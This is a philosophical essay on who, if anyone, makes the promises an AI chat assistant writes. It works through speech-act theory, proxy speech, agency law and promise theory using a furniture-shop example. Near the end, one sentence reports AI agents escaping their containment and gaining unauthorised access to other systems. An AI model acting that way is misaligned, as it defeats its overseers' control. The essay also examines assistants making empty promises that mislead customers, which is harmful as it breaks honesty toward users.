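# Whether AI systems can make promises or only speak for their builders and owners

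## What a promise is, and four answers to who makes a machine's promise

A promise is a commitment to someone to do something, and it ordinarily entitles that person to have it done. Until recently, nearly all promises came from people or from organisations run by people. AI systems now write sentences in the form of promises to customers, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether those sentences bind the system, the company that deployed it, the company that built it, or nobody.

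Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI assistant, a chat program that runs on a large language model (software that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it). The assistant tells a customer, "I will refund you by Friday, and I will remind you the day before." That sentence contains two promises, and they differ in who could keep them. The refund is a debt that only the shop can owe, because the customer paid the shop. The assistant has no money to pay it with, even if it has permission to start the transfer. No clerk at the shop knows about the reminder, so the customer will get it only if the software runs again on Thursday and sends it.

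Whether the software can do that depends on how the shop set it up. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot without a scheduling tool does nothing until the user writes again. Its offer to send a reminder tomorrow is therefore empty from the moment it appears. The paper writes a commitment as six items, c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the debt. For the reminder, y is the customer, α is sending the message, φ is the arrival of Thursday and δ is that day. The paper treats the AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions, as the debtor x, but whether it belongs in that role is disputed.

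### Promising as a speech act

Philosophers class promising as a speech act, an act a person performs by saying something. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words*, started from sentences such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". A person who says this in the right setting makes a bet rather than describing one, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

It can go wrong in other ways, though, and Austin listed six requirements. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must suit it. The participants must carry it out correctly, and completely. They must have the thoughts and intentions the procedure calls for, and they must afterwards act accordingly. If one of the first four requirements fails, the act misfires and does not take place, as when a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain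 may conduct. If one of the last two fails, the act takes place but is hollow, which Austin calls an abuse. Someone who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised. Austin rejected the idea that the real promise is an inward event which the words merely report, because a cheat could then claim that he had never promised.

If promising is not an inward act, the lack of an inner life is not enough to show that the furniture shop's assistant cannot promise. But Austin also took it for granted that "actions can only be performed by persons", and that whoever performs the act must be the one who utters the words. An anxious parent may say "he promises, don't you Willy?", but Willy must still say it himself. Writing adds a difficulty, because nothing ties a written sentence to its source as a voice ties speech to a speaker. Austin thought a signature provides that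 tie, but a chat window has no signature. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Chris Cousens raises the same worry about email, asking whether a reader has received a promise at all when a language model may have written the message that contains it.

The assistant's wording is ambiguous too. Austin observed that "I shall be there" can be a promise, a statement of intention, or a prediction, and that the hearer may have to ask which. "I will refund you by Friday" could be a commitment by the shop or a forecast of how long the bank will take. Adding the word "promise" would make the meaning clearer but wouldn't settle whether a promise was made, since words alone are never enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" without promising anything.

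The American philosopher John Searle gave the fullest early analysis of promising in *What is a Speech Act?* (1965). He set out nine conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a sincere promise without defects, and admitted that they would not cover odd and borderline promises. Several concern communication in general and require that speaker and hearer know the language, are conscious of what they are doing, and are not joking, acting in a play or speaking under threat. The rest are particular to promising. The speaker must speak of a future act of his own. The hearer must want the act done and the speaker must believe so, which is how a promise differs from a threat. It must not be obvious that the speaker would do the act anyway. The speaker must intend to do it, and must intend his words to place him under an obligation to do it, which Searle called the essential condition.

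A promise must concern the speaker's own act, which separates the refund from the reminder in the assistant's message. Searle wrote that one cannot promise that someone else will do something, though one can promise to see that they do it. "I will refund you" therefore works as a promise only if "I" means the shop, because the refund is the shop's act and the software cannot promise it. Tang and colleagues have the same rule in their classification, where "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the AI agent has no means of passing the task to a colleague. The reminder meets the requirement even if "I" means the software, because the software could send a message.

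Tang and colleagues, citing Searle's later work, hold that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act. In 1965 Searle did not list ability as a separate condition, because he reasoned that anyone who intends to do something must believe it possible. The two versions give different results when a speaker is honestly mistaken about what she can do. A friend who promises a lift, unaware that her car has been stolen, meets Searle's condition but not the stricter one. An assistant with no scheduler may likewise lack the information that it can't do what it promises. The companies that deploy such systems give the model a description of its tools but, according to Tang and colleagues, almost never tell it whether it will run again. Whether the assistant has any beliefs about its abilities is a separate question.

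To allow for insincere promises, Searle no longer required the speaker to intend to do the act, only to intend that his words make him responsible for having that intention. This is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds absurd. For machines, the change moves part of the difficulty from psychology to standing, because a promisor need not have the intention he professes but must be someone who can be answerable for lacking it. Other intentions remain in the analysis, including the intention to become bound and the intention that the hearer recognise this. Searle thought all language requires some intentions of this kind. Scholars can try to decipher Mayan hieroglyphs, for example, only because they suppose that the marks were carved by beings with intentions and not made by water erosion.

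### Why promises bind

Philosophers agree on much of what a promise does. It creates an obligation to the promisee in particular and gives the promisee a matching claim, as *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) explains. If a shop promises one customer a refund, only that customer can demand it. The obligation can give way to a weightier one. *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* (Brendan de Kenessey) adds that the promisee can release the promisor, and that a promise has no force without the promisee's uptake or when it results from coercion or deception. Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys the main accounts, three of which bear most directly on machines.

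One account traces the obligation to a social practice. David Hume, in his *Treatise* (1739–40), held that people who had never lived in society could not make promises even if they could read each other's thoughts. On his view, people learn from living in society that keeping their word is to their advantage, and moral feeling later reinforces this self-interest. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), rested the duty itself on the practice. Its central rule is that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless an excuse applies. Anyone who has voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just practice must do their part in it, so a promise-breaker is a kind of free rider. T. M. Scanlon objected that a broken promise wrongs the disappointed promisee before it wrongs the general public. To promise under this account, a machine would have to count as a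 participant in the practice, and on Rawls's version it would also have to have accepted benefits from it. A community could make the machine a participant by changing its rules. The second condition is harder to meet, because it requires that things can go well or badly for the machine. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue for a similar requirement on a different speech act: nothing can assert unless those it deals with can sanction it. The furniture shop meets both conditions, since it takes part in the practice and depends on customers' trust in its word.

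Scanlon's own account, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases promissory obligation on expectations that one person knowingly raises in another. It applies when A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A must aim to give that assurance and have good reason to think he has given it. B must know all this about A, A must intend B to know it and know that B does, and B must be aware of that as well. A must then do X, absent some special justification, unless B consents to its not being done. Critics object that this is circular, because B's natural reason for trusting A is that A is now under an obligation, yet the obligation is supposed to arise from B's trust. In the furniture case, the customer easily meets her side of the principle, since she wants the reminder and expects it. The promisor must also know what she wants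 and aim to reassure her. Anyone who denies that software has this knowledge and aim must look for them at the shop, which installed a chat assistant to reassure customers but does not know about this reminder. The account also has trouble with promisors whom nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that a new one raises no expectations. A customer who has learned to distrust chatbots is in much the same position as that friend's listeners, so if the obligation depends only on expectation, the assistant's words to such a customer bind nobody.

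On the remaining account, people have a power to bind themselves at will. Hume ridiculed older versions of this idea, comparing an obligation that springs from the will to transubstantiation. Joseph Raz describes such normative powers as abilities of people or institutions to change rights and duties by acts they intend to have that effect, where the ability rests on the value of having it. Promising lets people shape their lives by committing themselves to others. David Owens locates the value in what the promisee gains. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of you, and Owens thinks people often want this authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to predict what others will do. On Raz's view, a machine would have to be able to act with the intention of changing its own obligations, and its having that power would have to be valuable. He expressly allows for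 institutions, though he explains the value somewhat differently, so the shop qualifies. Owens's version at first seems more favorable to the machine, because the customer plainly has an interest in deciding whether the reminder comes. It remains open whether a claim against a piece of software would give her authority over anyone.

Outside these three accounts, Margaret Gilbert holds that a promise is a joint commitment, which promisor and promisee create by openly expressing their readiness to endorse a plan for the promisor's action. A machine could then promise only if it could commit itself jointly with a human. De Kenessey likewise treats a promise as a proposal for a joint decision, which takes effect unless the other party successfully challenges it. This account fits the case of a customer who reads the assistant's message and closes the window without replying. The German philosopher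 Adolf Reinach held in 1913 that promises by their nature create a claim and an obligation, and that this needs no deeper explanation. Salice and Massin side with him against Gilbert. If they are right, whether the assistant is bound depends on whether it performed the act of promising.

### Principals, proxies, legal agents and instruments

People often promise through others, so we need to distinguish principals, proxies and instruments. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf another acts or speaks. A proxy is someone or something whose words or acts count as the principal's own, such as a spokesperson who announces that a company will recall a product. An instrument is a thing someone uses to act, such as the pen that signs a cheque, and has no standing of its own in the act.

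The term "legal agent" is narrower than "proxy". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal manifests assent that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. A sales clerk in the furniture shop fits this definition. The AI assistant does not, at least as American law is now understood, because the law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Calling the assistant an "AI agent" therefore gives it no legal status. It could still be more than an instrument in other senses, since a philosopher may call it a proxy because its words count as the shop's, without supposing that it consented to anything.

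A deployed AI system usually has more than one possible principal. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, here the shop, puts the system to use, writes its instructions and decides which tools it gets. The user, here the customer, converses with it, although a customer who sent her own AI agent to haggle with the shop would be a principal herself. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the companies that host the models and those that build applications on them, and argues that the joint influence of all these parties disrupts the two-party relationship that agency law presupposes. In the case of the reminder, for example, the developer's training made the model inclined to offer help in the first person, the shop left out the scheduler, and the customer may have prompted the offer by worrying about the date.

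Even writers who agree that someone speaks through the machine disagree about who it is. Guido Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes two views. Philip Nickel places ultimate responsibility for artificial speech with persons or companies, or else with nobody. Green and Michel hold that a language system performs speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr accepts that a machine acts as a proxy in purchases. Someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has a contract with Amazon, and if socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects this account for much of what a more advanced assistant would say in conversation, such as a promise to buy a product once it comes on sale. The refund resembles the chocolate order, while the reminder is closer to the promise to buy a product, which Löhr thinks no company has made.

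### The four answers

Who promised is a narrower question than who must pay. The shop may owe the refund under its terms of sale whatever its assistant wrote, and it may have to compensate a customer it misled even if nobody made a promise. There are four main answers to the question of who promised.

One answer is that the principal makes the promise through the machine. The assistant's "I" stands for the shop, or in some versions the developer, and that party owes the customer the refund and the reminder.

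One answer, from promise theory, is that every part that acts independently promises for itself, so the shop is responsible for the payment and the assistant for the message. In this theory, "promise" means an agent's announcement of how it intends to behave and doesn't imply an obligation.

The AI system makes the promise itself, and a customer who receives no reminder has a complaint against the assistant. Löhr leans towards this view for the most sophisticated chatbots, and thinks it is better to broaden the notion of responsibility than to conclude that these chatbots do not speak.

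One answer is that nobody makes the promise, because the assistant's sentence has the form of a promise but no promisor. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) gives one argument for this answer. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and so cannot understand other minds in the way that speech acts require.

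## The view that the machine speaks for its builder or owner

People who hold that the machine speaks for a company accept that the furniture shop's assistant composed the message about the refund and the reminder. They argue that a company still made the promise, just as a manager makes the promises in a letter that a secretary drafts.

Supporters of this view argue that the assistant's behaviour comes from the companies behind it. A developer trained the model to offer help in the first person, and the shop gave it instructions about refunds. The shop deployed it so that customers would rely on what it writes, and when they do, the shop sells more furniture and pays fewer clerks. If Friday passes without a refund, only a person or a company can pay the money, offer a meaningful apology or take the blame. A promise must be made by someone who can answer for it, and here only the companies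 could do so.

This is a good argument for making companies answer for what their machines write, but it doesn't show that the companies promise anything. Suppose a toymaker sells a doll with a recorded voice that swears eternal friendship. The toymaker chose the words, hopes they will charm children and earns money from them, yet nobody thinks it has promised to be a child's friend. Something more is needed to make a machine's words the company's own.

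### What people and machines each contribute

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that a computer system never acts alone. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an "intending to act"; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause this behavior; the behavior has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the first, because they have no intending to act. For her, intending to act arises from freedom and explains why one of two people with the same beliefs and desires acts while the other does not. Some computer systems are unpredictable, but she sees no way to know whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters.

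Johnson holds that a machine's action belongs to its designer, the machine and its user together, because the designer builds the machine to behave in a certain way and the user sets it going. She therefore does not conclude that machines are morally neutral. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. The soldiers who laid it never intended to kill that child, but their intentions and the designer's explain why it lay there and why it exploded. She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it does. Johnson thinks their part in the harm is the same, because they took the risk of launching something they did not fully understand.

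Her argument counts against a shop that claims nobody could have predicted the assistant's words, but it fits harms better than promises. The soldiers can be to blame for a death they did not intend, because people can be at fault for the risks they take. But nobody makes a promise just by taking the risk that a machine will produce the words of one. On Searle's analysis, the promisor must intend the words to create an obligation. Johnson is concerned with moral action in general and does not say which of the designer, the machine and the user makes the promise.

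Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) separates the content of a message from its force, meaning what someone does with the words, such as asserting, asking or promising. Writing before large language models, Nickel argued that programs that generated driving directions or summarised a sick infant's condition for doctors were authors of a kind. The content of the driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk doesn't come from any engineer, because perhaps no human being had considered them until a computer assembled them. A thermometer is different, since a designer who knows the temperature can predict what it will show. Nickel traces the force of a program's speech, however, to whoever bears ultimate responsibility for it. He finds it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, because a machine cannot vouch for its own reliability.

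Nickel illustrates the division with a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands and leaves these to her. Lisa must be able to talk to a shopkeeper and adapt a little to what she finds, but she needs no general competence in business. If someone later asks why the family bought whole wheat flour, the question goes to Bart. Nickel calls this arrangement proxy speech, and he thinks software can take Lisa's place.

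The division also explains how a machine's promise can be insincere. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's stores. The system's statements are deliberately less truthful than drivers expect, even though the system conceals no belief of its own. Similarly, if the furniture shop told its assistant to promise refunds by Friday while holding back every payment for a month, the shop would be insincere, and we could say so without deciding whether the assistant has a mind.

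Nickel allows that a machine utterance may have no responsible speaker, and holds that legal and institutional norms partly determine whether it has one. He worries that an airline whose automated system sells tickets at outdated prices could disown the sales because they did not reflect its intentions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against the opposite mistake of holding individuals responsible for claims they never asserted. For these writers, people have to establish the link between a company and a machine's words, so the link may not exist.

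### How a spokesperson commits a group

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains how such a link works between human beings. A spokesperson has her standing only because a community recognises it, just as a twenty-dollar bill works as money only because a community treats it as money. The principal must authorise her, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that the principal has chosen her. Her words then commit the principal as if he had spoken them himself, even if he is asleep at the time. She need not believe what she says, and if the principal knows it is false, he is the one who is lying.

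Groups raise a further problem, because a group may be able to speak only through a spokesperson. Ludwig describes a chess club whose members vote on whether the library is central enough, open at a convenient time and well enough equipped for their meetings. The members fall into three equal blocs, and each bloc rejects a different claim. Every claim therefore wins a two-thirds majority, and the club announces that the library meets all its requirements, though no member believes this. Ludwig counts the announcement as sincere as long as the members are jointly committed to acting on it.

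This supports the view that the shop makes the promises. Nobody at the shop has to have this customer's refund in mind, as long as the shop is set up to act on what its assistant writes. The assistant also seems to meet the requirements for a spokesperson, since the shop put it on its website under the shop's name, and customers know what a shop's chat window is for.

The assistant fits Ludwig's account badly in other respects, one of which is its use of "I". Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis, denying that the White House had ordered surveillance of American citizens, had to say "neither Barack Obama nor any White House official", because "neither I" would have referred to Lewis himself. But in a recorded message, "I" refers to whoever left the message. Human clerks blur this distinction every day when they say "I'll refund you" and customers take it as the shop's promise. The pronoun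 therefore hardly matters for a refund, but in an assistant's "I will remind you", "I" could as easily mean the software as the shop.

The other, deeper difficulty is that Ludwig's spokesperson must be an agent who intentionally exercises her agency in the role. Miguel Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, agrees and separates authorship from ownership. A principal is the author of what an authorised proxy does, whereas the owner of a dog that bites someone only owns the consequences, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. If Johnson is right that computers have no intentions to act, then on these accounts the shop cannot speak through its assistant as it speaks through a press officer. Defenders of the view therefore cannot simply combine Johnson's account of machines with Ludwig's account of proxies.

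Defenders of this view can respond by following Nickel and holding that a proxy needs only narrow abilities. But Lisa, though young, intends to buy the flour, so the comparison assumes some of what needs to be proved. Alternatively, they can drop the word "proxy" and treat the assistant as an instrument the shop writes with, like a printing press. That works well for sentences someone at the shop has chosen, but less well for sentences nobody there has seen.

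### Text written in advance, authority given in advance, and later approval

A principal can write the text in advance. Lewis read out a statement that Obama's office had prepared, and Obama's intention covered the exact words. If the furniture shop's staff wrote "You will have your refund by Friday" and the software displays it to customers who return goods before Tuesday, the promise is plainly the shop's, and the software needs no more agency than a poster. If the staff also wrote the offer of a reminder, that promise is the shop's too, and it is empty if the shop has not installed a scheduler to send the reminder. This approach is limited because the principal can disavow anything outside the script, and a language model composes most of its sentences afresh.

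A principal can also authorize someone in advance to speak for him and leave the wording to the speaker. Ludwig holds that only the gist then belongs to the principal. When Marie Harf of the US State Department told an interviewer "I think there's a few stages here" about the fight against the militant group ISIS, the administration could be said to have claimed that its plan had stages, but not that Harf thought so. The principal may disown any detail more specific than what he intended to convey. This rule suits statements better than promises, because a listener usually loses little when a detail of a policy statement is disowned, but the date in a promise determines whether the promisor has kept it. If the shop could disown "by Friday" as a detail, it could accept the promise as its own and still ignore the deadline.

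In a note, Ludwig mentions a stronger kind of authority that removes the problem. Some proxies, such as the holder of a general power of attorney, can make the principal's policy as well as report it, and they can commit the principal to things he never intended. Whether "by Friday" binds the shop therefore depends on which kind of authority the shop gave the assistant. If the assistant can only look up the returns policy, and the policy allows ten days, then "by Friday" is a bad paraphrase that the shop could disown. If the shop has connected the assistant to its payment system and told it to settle refunds, it has given the assistant something close to a power of attorney for that purpose, and the date is part of what the assistant settled. Neither kind of authority covers the reminder unless the shop's instructions include following up with customers.

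The last route is approval after the fact. A principal may endorse words that exceeded the spokesperson's authority, and he then stands behind them as if he had intended them. Ludwig suggests that silence often counts as endorsement when the principal clearly knows of the words and has had a chance to disown them. If an employee reads the conversation on Wednesday and approves the refund, the shop has adopted the promise, whatever its status before. But a shop whose assistant holds thousands of conversations a day will read few of them, and its silence about the rest does not count as endorsement. This route is nearly useless for the reminder, because someone at the shop would have to notice the offer before Thursday. An endorsement on Friday would be too late for the reminder, though it could support an apology.

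### Whether the shop or the developer is the principal

Green and Michel's choice of the engineers has some merit, because the developer did more than anyone to shape how the assistant speaks, including its readiness to say "I will". But training a speaker does not necessarily commit the trainer to what the speaker says. If a drama school had taught Obama's spokesman to speak persuasively, his statements would not have committed the school.

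Garcia-Godinez gives a more precise reason for choosing the shop over the developer. A principal can authorise only what it has the standing to do itself. Someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it, and a developer with no claim on the furniture shop's money cannot authorise anyone to pay it out. The developer also fails Ludwig's requirement about the audience, because the customer may not know which company trained the model, and that company has not invited the customer to rely on its word.

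An agent can sometimes pass its authority on to another. In Garcia-Godinez's example, a trade union authorises its steward to engage a consulting company, which then acts for the union. Similarly, if the furniture shop hires a customer-service firm to run the assistant, the promise can still be the shop's, provided that the shop allowed the firm to pass its authority on. The developer has no part in this delegation, since it sells a component and acts for nobody in the sale of furniture. It may owe the shop a remedy if the model keeps offering services it has no tools to perform, and on Johnson's account the developer's design choices are open to moral criticism, but neither means that it promised the customer anything. A developer that offers an assistant to the public under its own name is also the deployer, so by the same reasoning it is the principal.

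### Löhr's objection

Löhr accepts this view for simple purchases but tests it on Alexa 2.0, an imagined successor to Amazon's assistant. It controls the user's household devices, keeps her company and adapts to her. Amazon warns in the manual that it will make mistakes, that it may need a year to learn her preferences, and that she must use it for that year before she can return it. Because Amazon has sold her a machine that learns, the errors it makes while learning are not defects.

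In Löhr's example, a user tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six o'clock and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and repeat that the device is still learning. Later, Alexa "promises" to buy her a new Amazon product once it becomes available, but fails to do so. She asks Amazon for the reason. The company can check whether the underlying program works correctly, but it cannot find out why Alexa did not place the order, because the learned part of the system is opaque. If such failures continued after the learning period, Amazon would be liable for a defective product. Löhr describes that as a breach of Amazon's own undertaking about the device, not of the promise to buy the product.

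Philosophers had already described "responsibility gaps", in which people want to hold someone responsible for what a learning machine did, but nobody controlled it or could have foreseen the result. In an example from Andreas Matthias, an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Critics answer that such events are accidents, for which nobody need be responsible. Löhr thinks this answer doesn't work for speech. A delay can happen without anyone being responsible for it, but it is hard to say what a promise would be if nobody owed anything under it.

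The duty must also be owed to the promisee in particular, whereas a negligent driver answers to the whole community. Löhr's speech act responsibility gap arises when a particular person seems to have received a promise but nobody can appropriately owe her that duty. Amazon does not owe it, because it did not control or foresee what Alexa said, and Alexa does not seem capable of owing anything.

Löhr sees two ways to respond. The first is to deny that such chatbots speak at all, but he thinks this would leave people with no language for what chatbots do, because the only words available, such as "promise", "order" and "state", imply commitments. He prefers the second, which is to deliberately broaden the concept of responsibility, a kind of revision philosophers call conceptual engineering. He argues for it mainly from the drawbacks of the first and doesn't work out what a user could demand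 from a chatbot that was responsible in this broader sense. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), also take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions of their own. But Löhr concedes in a footnote that speech acts might make sense without obligations, and claims only that they normally have them. If speech acts can make sense without obligations, people could still call Alexa's sentence a promise, in a thin sense, while agreeing that it binds nobody.

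Löhr's argument that the company is not the promisor is also weaker than it first appears. Promises are owed to particular people, but companies can owe things to particular people too, and Löhr himself accepts that Amazon owes chocolate to the customer who ordered it. A blameless failure also does not show that there was no promise. A friend whose car breaks down on the way to collect you still promised you a lift, but has an excuse for not providing it. Löhr needs to show that Amazon was never the promisor, and for that he relies on its lack of control and foresight.

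### How far general authority reaches

The natural reply is that general authority has never required the principal to know everything the agent will say. Bart doesn't know which flour Lisa will choose. Ludwig says one advantage of a spokesperson is that she can answer questions her principal did not anticipate. A company that knowingly gives a machine a job whose details it cannot predict is in a similar position, since it agreed to not knowing them. This reply succeeds for the refund. The shop asked the assistant to settle refunds and the assistant settled one, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the shop foresaw the sentence it used.

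Alexa's promise to buy the product is harder to explain this way because the user owns the device. In the furniture shop, a company deploys the assistant and a customer receives the promise. In Löhr's story, the user bought Alexa, gives it instructions and would pay for the product, so if Alexa acts for anyone in making the purchase, it acts for her. Treating the deployer as the promisor would then mean that she had promised something to herself. Amazon is another possible promisor, since one could argue that by building a shopping assistant it authorized the assistant to accept advance orders. But Amazon's manual told the user not to rely on Alexa yet, which counts against the idea that Amazon promised her anything. General authority therefore explains the promises a deployer's machine makes to outsiders much better than those a person's own machine makes to her.

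The reply also covers only what the assistant was authorised to say. Suppose the shop's instructions cover refunds and deliveries, and the assistant adds the reminder unprompted. When a human spokesperson exceeds her authority, Garcia-Godinez treats what she did as her own act and holds that she must compensate the principal for any damage, although the principal may also be liable if it supervised her badly. This rule works because the spokesperson is a person who can be held responsible. Applied to the reminder, it makes the software the promise's author, which the view was meant to avoid. Löhr's gap therefore reappears in a narrower form, which arises whenever a machine can write promises its deployer never authorised, even without learning or a year of adaptation.

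A shop might try to close the gap by authorising everything its assistant writes, but it would then owe a free sofa to any customer who talked the assistant into offering one. Shops can give human clerks broad authority because clerks have their own sense of what the job includes. A shop might instead post a notice that nothing the assistant writes commits it. Customers would then know that the assistant lacks authority, and by Ludwig's conditions even the refund would no longer be the shop's promise. The notice would also conflict with the purpose of the chat window, which is to get customers to rely on what they read there. Ludwig describes a similar manoeuvre by Donald Trump's spokeswoman Sarah Huckabee Sanders. In an interview she attacked Obama's credibility over the surveillance claim, inviting viewers to take this as the president's opinion, but also said that she could not speak for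 the president. Courts have begun to decide whether companies can encourage customers to rely on an assistant while denying that its words commit them.

The shop can fix the problem with the reminder by installing a scheduler and telling the assistant to offer reminders. The offer then falls under general authority, as the refund does. The shop can also instruct the assistant not to offer reminders, although a language model may not always comply. Until it does one or the other, a customer who relied on the message has a better case that the shop misled her, by having her deal with a machine that makes such offers, than that it broke a promise.

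## Promise theory: each agent promises only its own behaviour

Nobody at the furniture shop authorised the reminder, which makes it hard to attribute the promise to the company. The computer scientist Mark Burgess holds that only the part of a system that controls a behaviour can promise it. The shop can therefore promise a payment and its assistant can promise a message, but neither can promise what the other will do. Promises in this sense, which can usefully be called "technical promises", carry no obligation. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) adds that they carry no guarantee either, since an agent's declaration of its intention may turn out to be inaccurate.

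### Where the theory came from

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, dates the theory to 2004, and his first paper on it followed in 2005. He wanted to describe CFEngine, a 1993 program for managing data centres. Each computer runs its own copy of CFEngine, which compares the computer's settings with a policy it has accepted and repairs any differences. *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory*, on Burgess's website, likens such a policy to the picture of a cake in a cookbook rather than the recipe. The repair brings the computer from its present state to the one the policy describes, and changes nothing if the computer is already in that state. The software can therefore repeat the repair safely, and administrators don't need to know each computer's state beforehand.

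Other researchers described such systems with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which a controller specifies what each machine must do. Burgess thought this was unrealistic because several controllers may issue conflicting obligations, and the machine that receives them cannot resolve the conflict without consulting every controller. A machine that declares only its own intentions has all the information it needs to make them consistent.

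*Promise Theory* (second edition, 2019), the textbook Burgess wrote with Jan Bergstra of the University of Amsterdam, defines an agent as any part of a system that can change or act independently. People, companies, programs, door handles and electrons all qualify. An intention is a possible behaviour that an agent selects from several. It requires no consciousness, so even an automatic gearbox has something like an intention when it selects a gear. Johnson's "intending to act", which she ties to human freedom, is far more demanding.

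In promise theory, an intention becomes a promise when other agents learn of it. An imposition is an attempt to get another agent to do something it has not agreed to in advance, and may be anything from a hint to a command. An imposition that carries a penalty for non-compliance is an obligation. An assessment is an agent's own judgement about whether someone has kept a promise. Two agents may assess the same promise differently, and neither judgement automatically overrides the other.

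These definitions cover many cases that Searle's analysis excludes. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, count "I promise you that I fed your cat" as a promise, although the act is in the past. They would even let a tour operator promise good weather. On their account, someone who tells a third person about plans for a friend's surprise party has already promised the party to the friend, who knows nothing of it. For de Kenessey, by contrast, a promise has no force without the promisee's uptake.

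A technical promise is only what the agent announces, so it may not match what the agent will do. Bergstra and Burgess distinguish five cases. The agent may have a settled plan, a passing intention, no intention, a hidden intention that conflicts with the announced one (which makes the promise a deception), or an intention that everyone can see does not fit the facts. The assistant's offer of a reminder seems to have no intention behind it, since the software is neither preparing to send the message on Thursday nor working to prevent it.

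### Offers, acceptances and conditions

Burgess writes a technical promise as an arrow from the agent that makes it to the agent that receives it. If the shop S offers the customer C some behaviour b, the notation is

S —(+b)→ C

The plus sign marks an offer. The customer's acceptance is a separate promise of her own, with a minus sign:

C —(−b)→ S

The shop's offer does not oblige the customer to accept, and they exchange nothing unless both do what they declared. If the shop offers b₁ and the customer accepts b₂, they can exchange only the overlap, b₁ ∩ b₂. For example, if the shop offers refunds to a card or as store credit and the customer accepts only card refunds, the overlap is a card refund. If she accepts only cash, the overlap is empty and she gets no refund, although the shop has broken no promise.

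A customer who types "refund me now" is making an imposition, which works only because the shop has already promised to accept requests for refunds. The shop's instructions to its assistant are impositions too. Burgess describes a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, as a vague constraint on what the model is already set up to offer, so the assistant may not always follow the shop's instructions.

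A conditional promise has the form b|c, meaning b if c. Burgess's example is "if the book arrives, I will read it by Monday". He and Bergstra hold that this becomes a promise only if the promiser also promises to accept the book when it comes and lets the promisee know this, because otherwise the promisee cannot tell whether the condition has any chance of being met.

To apply this rule to the reminder, let m be the message and w a signal that wakes the software on Thursday. The assistant can send m only if it receives w, so it can promise only m|w. To complete that promise, it would have to accept w from a scheduler, and the shop has not installed one. The assistant actually said "I will remind you the day before", which leaves out the condition. As worded, this is a promise in the theory's technical sense, and the assistant will fail to keep it. Tang and colleagues reach much the same result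 by calling the commitment empty, but they treat it as a debt that cannot come due, while Burgess's theory does not involve debt.

Conditions can also block an exchange. If the shop will pay only after it has the sofa back, and the customer will return the sofa only after she has her money, neither will act. Burgess points out that one party has to act unconditionally and risk that the other will not follow. Shops usually leave this risk with the customer, who has to return the sofa and rely on the promise of a refund.

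### From resistors to AI agents

In 2008 Bergstra and Burgess allowed four types of promiser: objects without intelligence, non-human animate agents, intelligent artificial agents and humans. They worked out their definitions only for the last two. For an object, they suggested imagining an intelligent agent who promises on its behalf, and left the details for later. Their example is a resistor, an electronic component whose coloured bands indicate a resistance of, say, 500 ohms to within 5 per cent. An engineer relies on the bands without asking who made the promise or whether the resistor is intelligent.

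The textbook keeps the resistor example but explains it differently, arguing that inanimate objects "frequently serve as proxies for human intent". By April 2026 Burgess thought this explanation quickly becomes cumbersome, even for a simple machine like a door handle, which goes on promising to open a door long after its inventor has gone.

Burgess (2026) goes further in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written in August 2026 after reports that AI agents had escaped their containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. He still asks whose intentions an artificial agent contains. But an AI agent may combine parts from many authors and vendors, and he thinks tracing its behaviour to all of them may be as impractical as explaining a person as the product of a culture. At some point it becomes easier to call the agent a new individual.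 He imagines people treating AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

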